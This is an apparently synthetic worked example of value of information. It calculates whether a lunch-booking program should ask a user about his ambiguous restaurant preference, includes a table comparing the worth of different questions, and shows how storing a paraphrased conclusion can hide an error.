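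To apply the rule to Tom, suppose the lunch program has this entry: "Nadia asked 'Thai or Indian on Friday?' and named both options. Tom said 'I prefer Thai to Indian.'" A month later, it has to choose between the Indian restaurant and the pizzeria for him. As before, ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and are independent of one another. The program assigns a 50% chance that Tom was talking only about that Friday. If he was, his expected rating for Indian food is 5, and if he wasn't, it is 3.33, so the program's estimate is 4.17. His expected rating for pizza is 5, so the program would book the pizzeria if it didn't ask him.

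| Question to Tom | Average rating of the lunch it then books | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | |
| "Did you only mean that Friday?" | 5.00 | 0 |
| "Would you be happy with Indian?" (yes if he rates it above 5) | 5.83 | 0.83 |
| "Indian or pizza?" | 6.25 | 1.25 |

Asking Tom what he meant wouldn't improve the program's choice. If he says yes, the two restaurants are tied, and if he says no, pizza is ahead, so the program can do no better than the pizzeria either way. The last question, "Indian or pizza?", is the most useful because it always identifies the lunch he would rather have. That lunch scores 6.67 on average if his remark was only about that Friday and 5.83 if it wasn't. If bothering Tom takes half a point off the score, the program should ask him this question. If the Indian restaurant is closed that day, no answer could change the booking, so the program shouldn't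 ask him anything.

Suppose the program had instead stored Nadia's conclusion, "Tom dislikes Indian food", and took this to mean a rating below 5. The same question would then be worth only 0.42. That is less than the cost of asking, so the program would book the pizzeria without asking Tom and never find out that the note was wrong.
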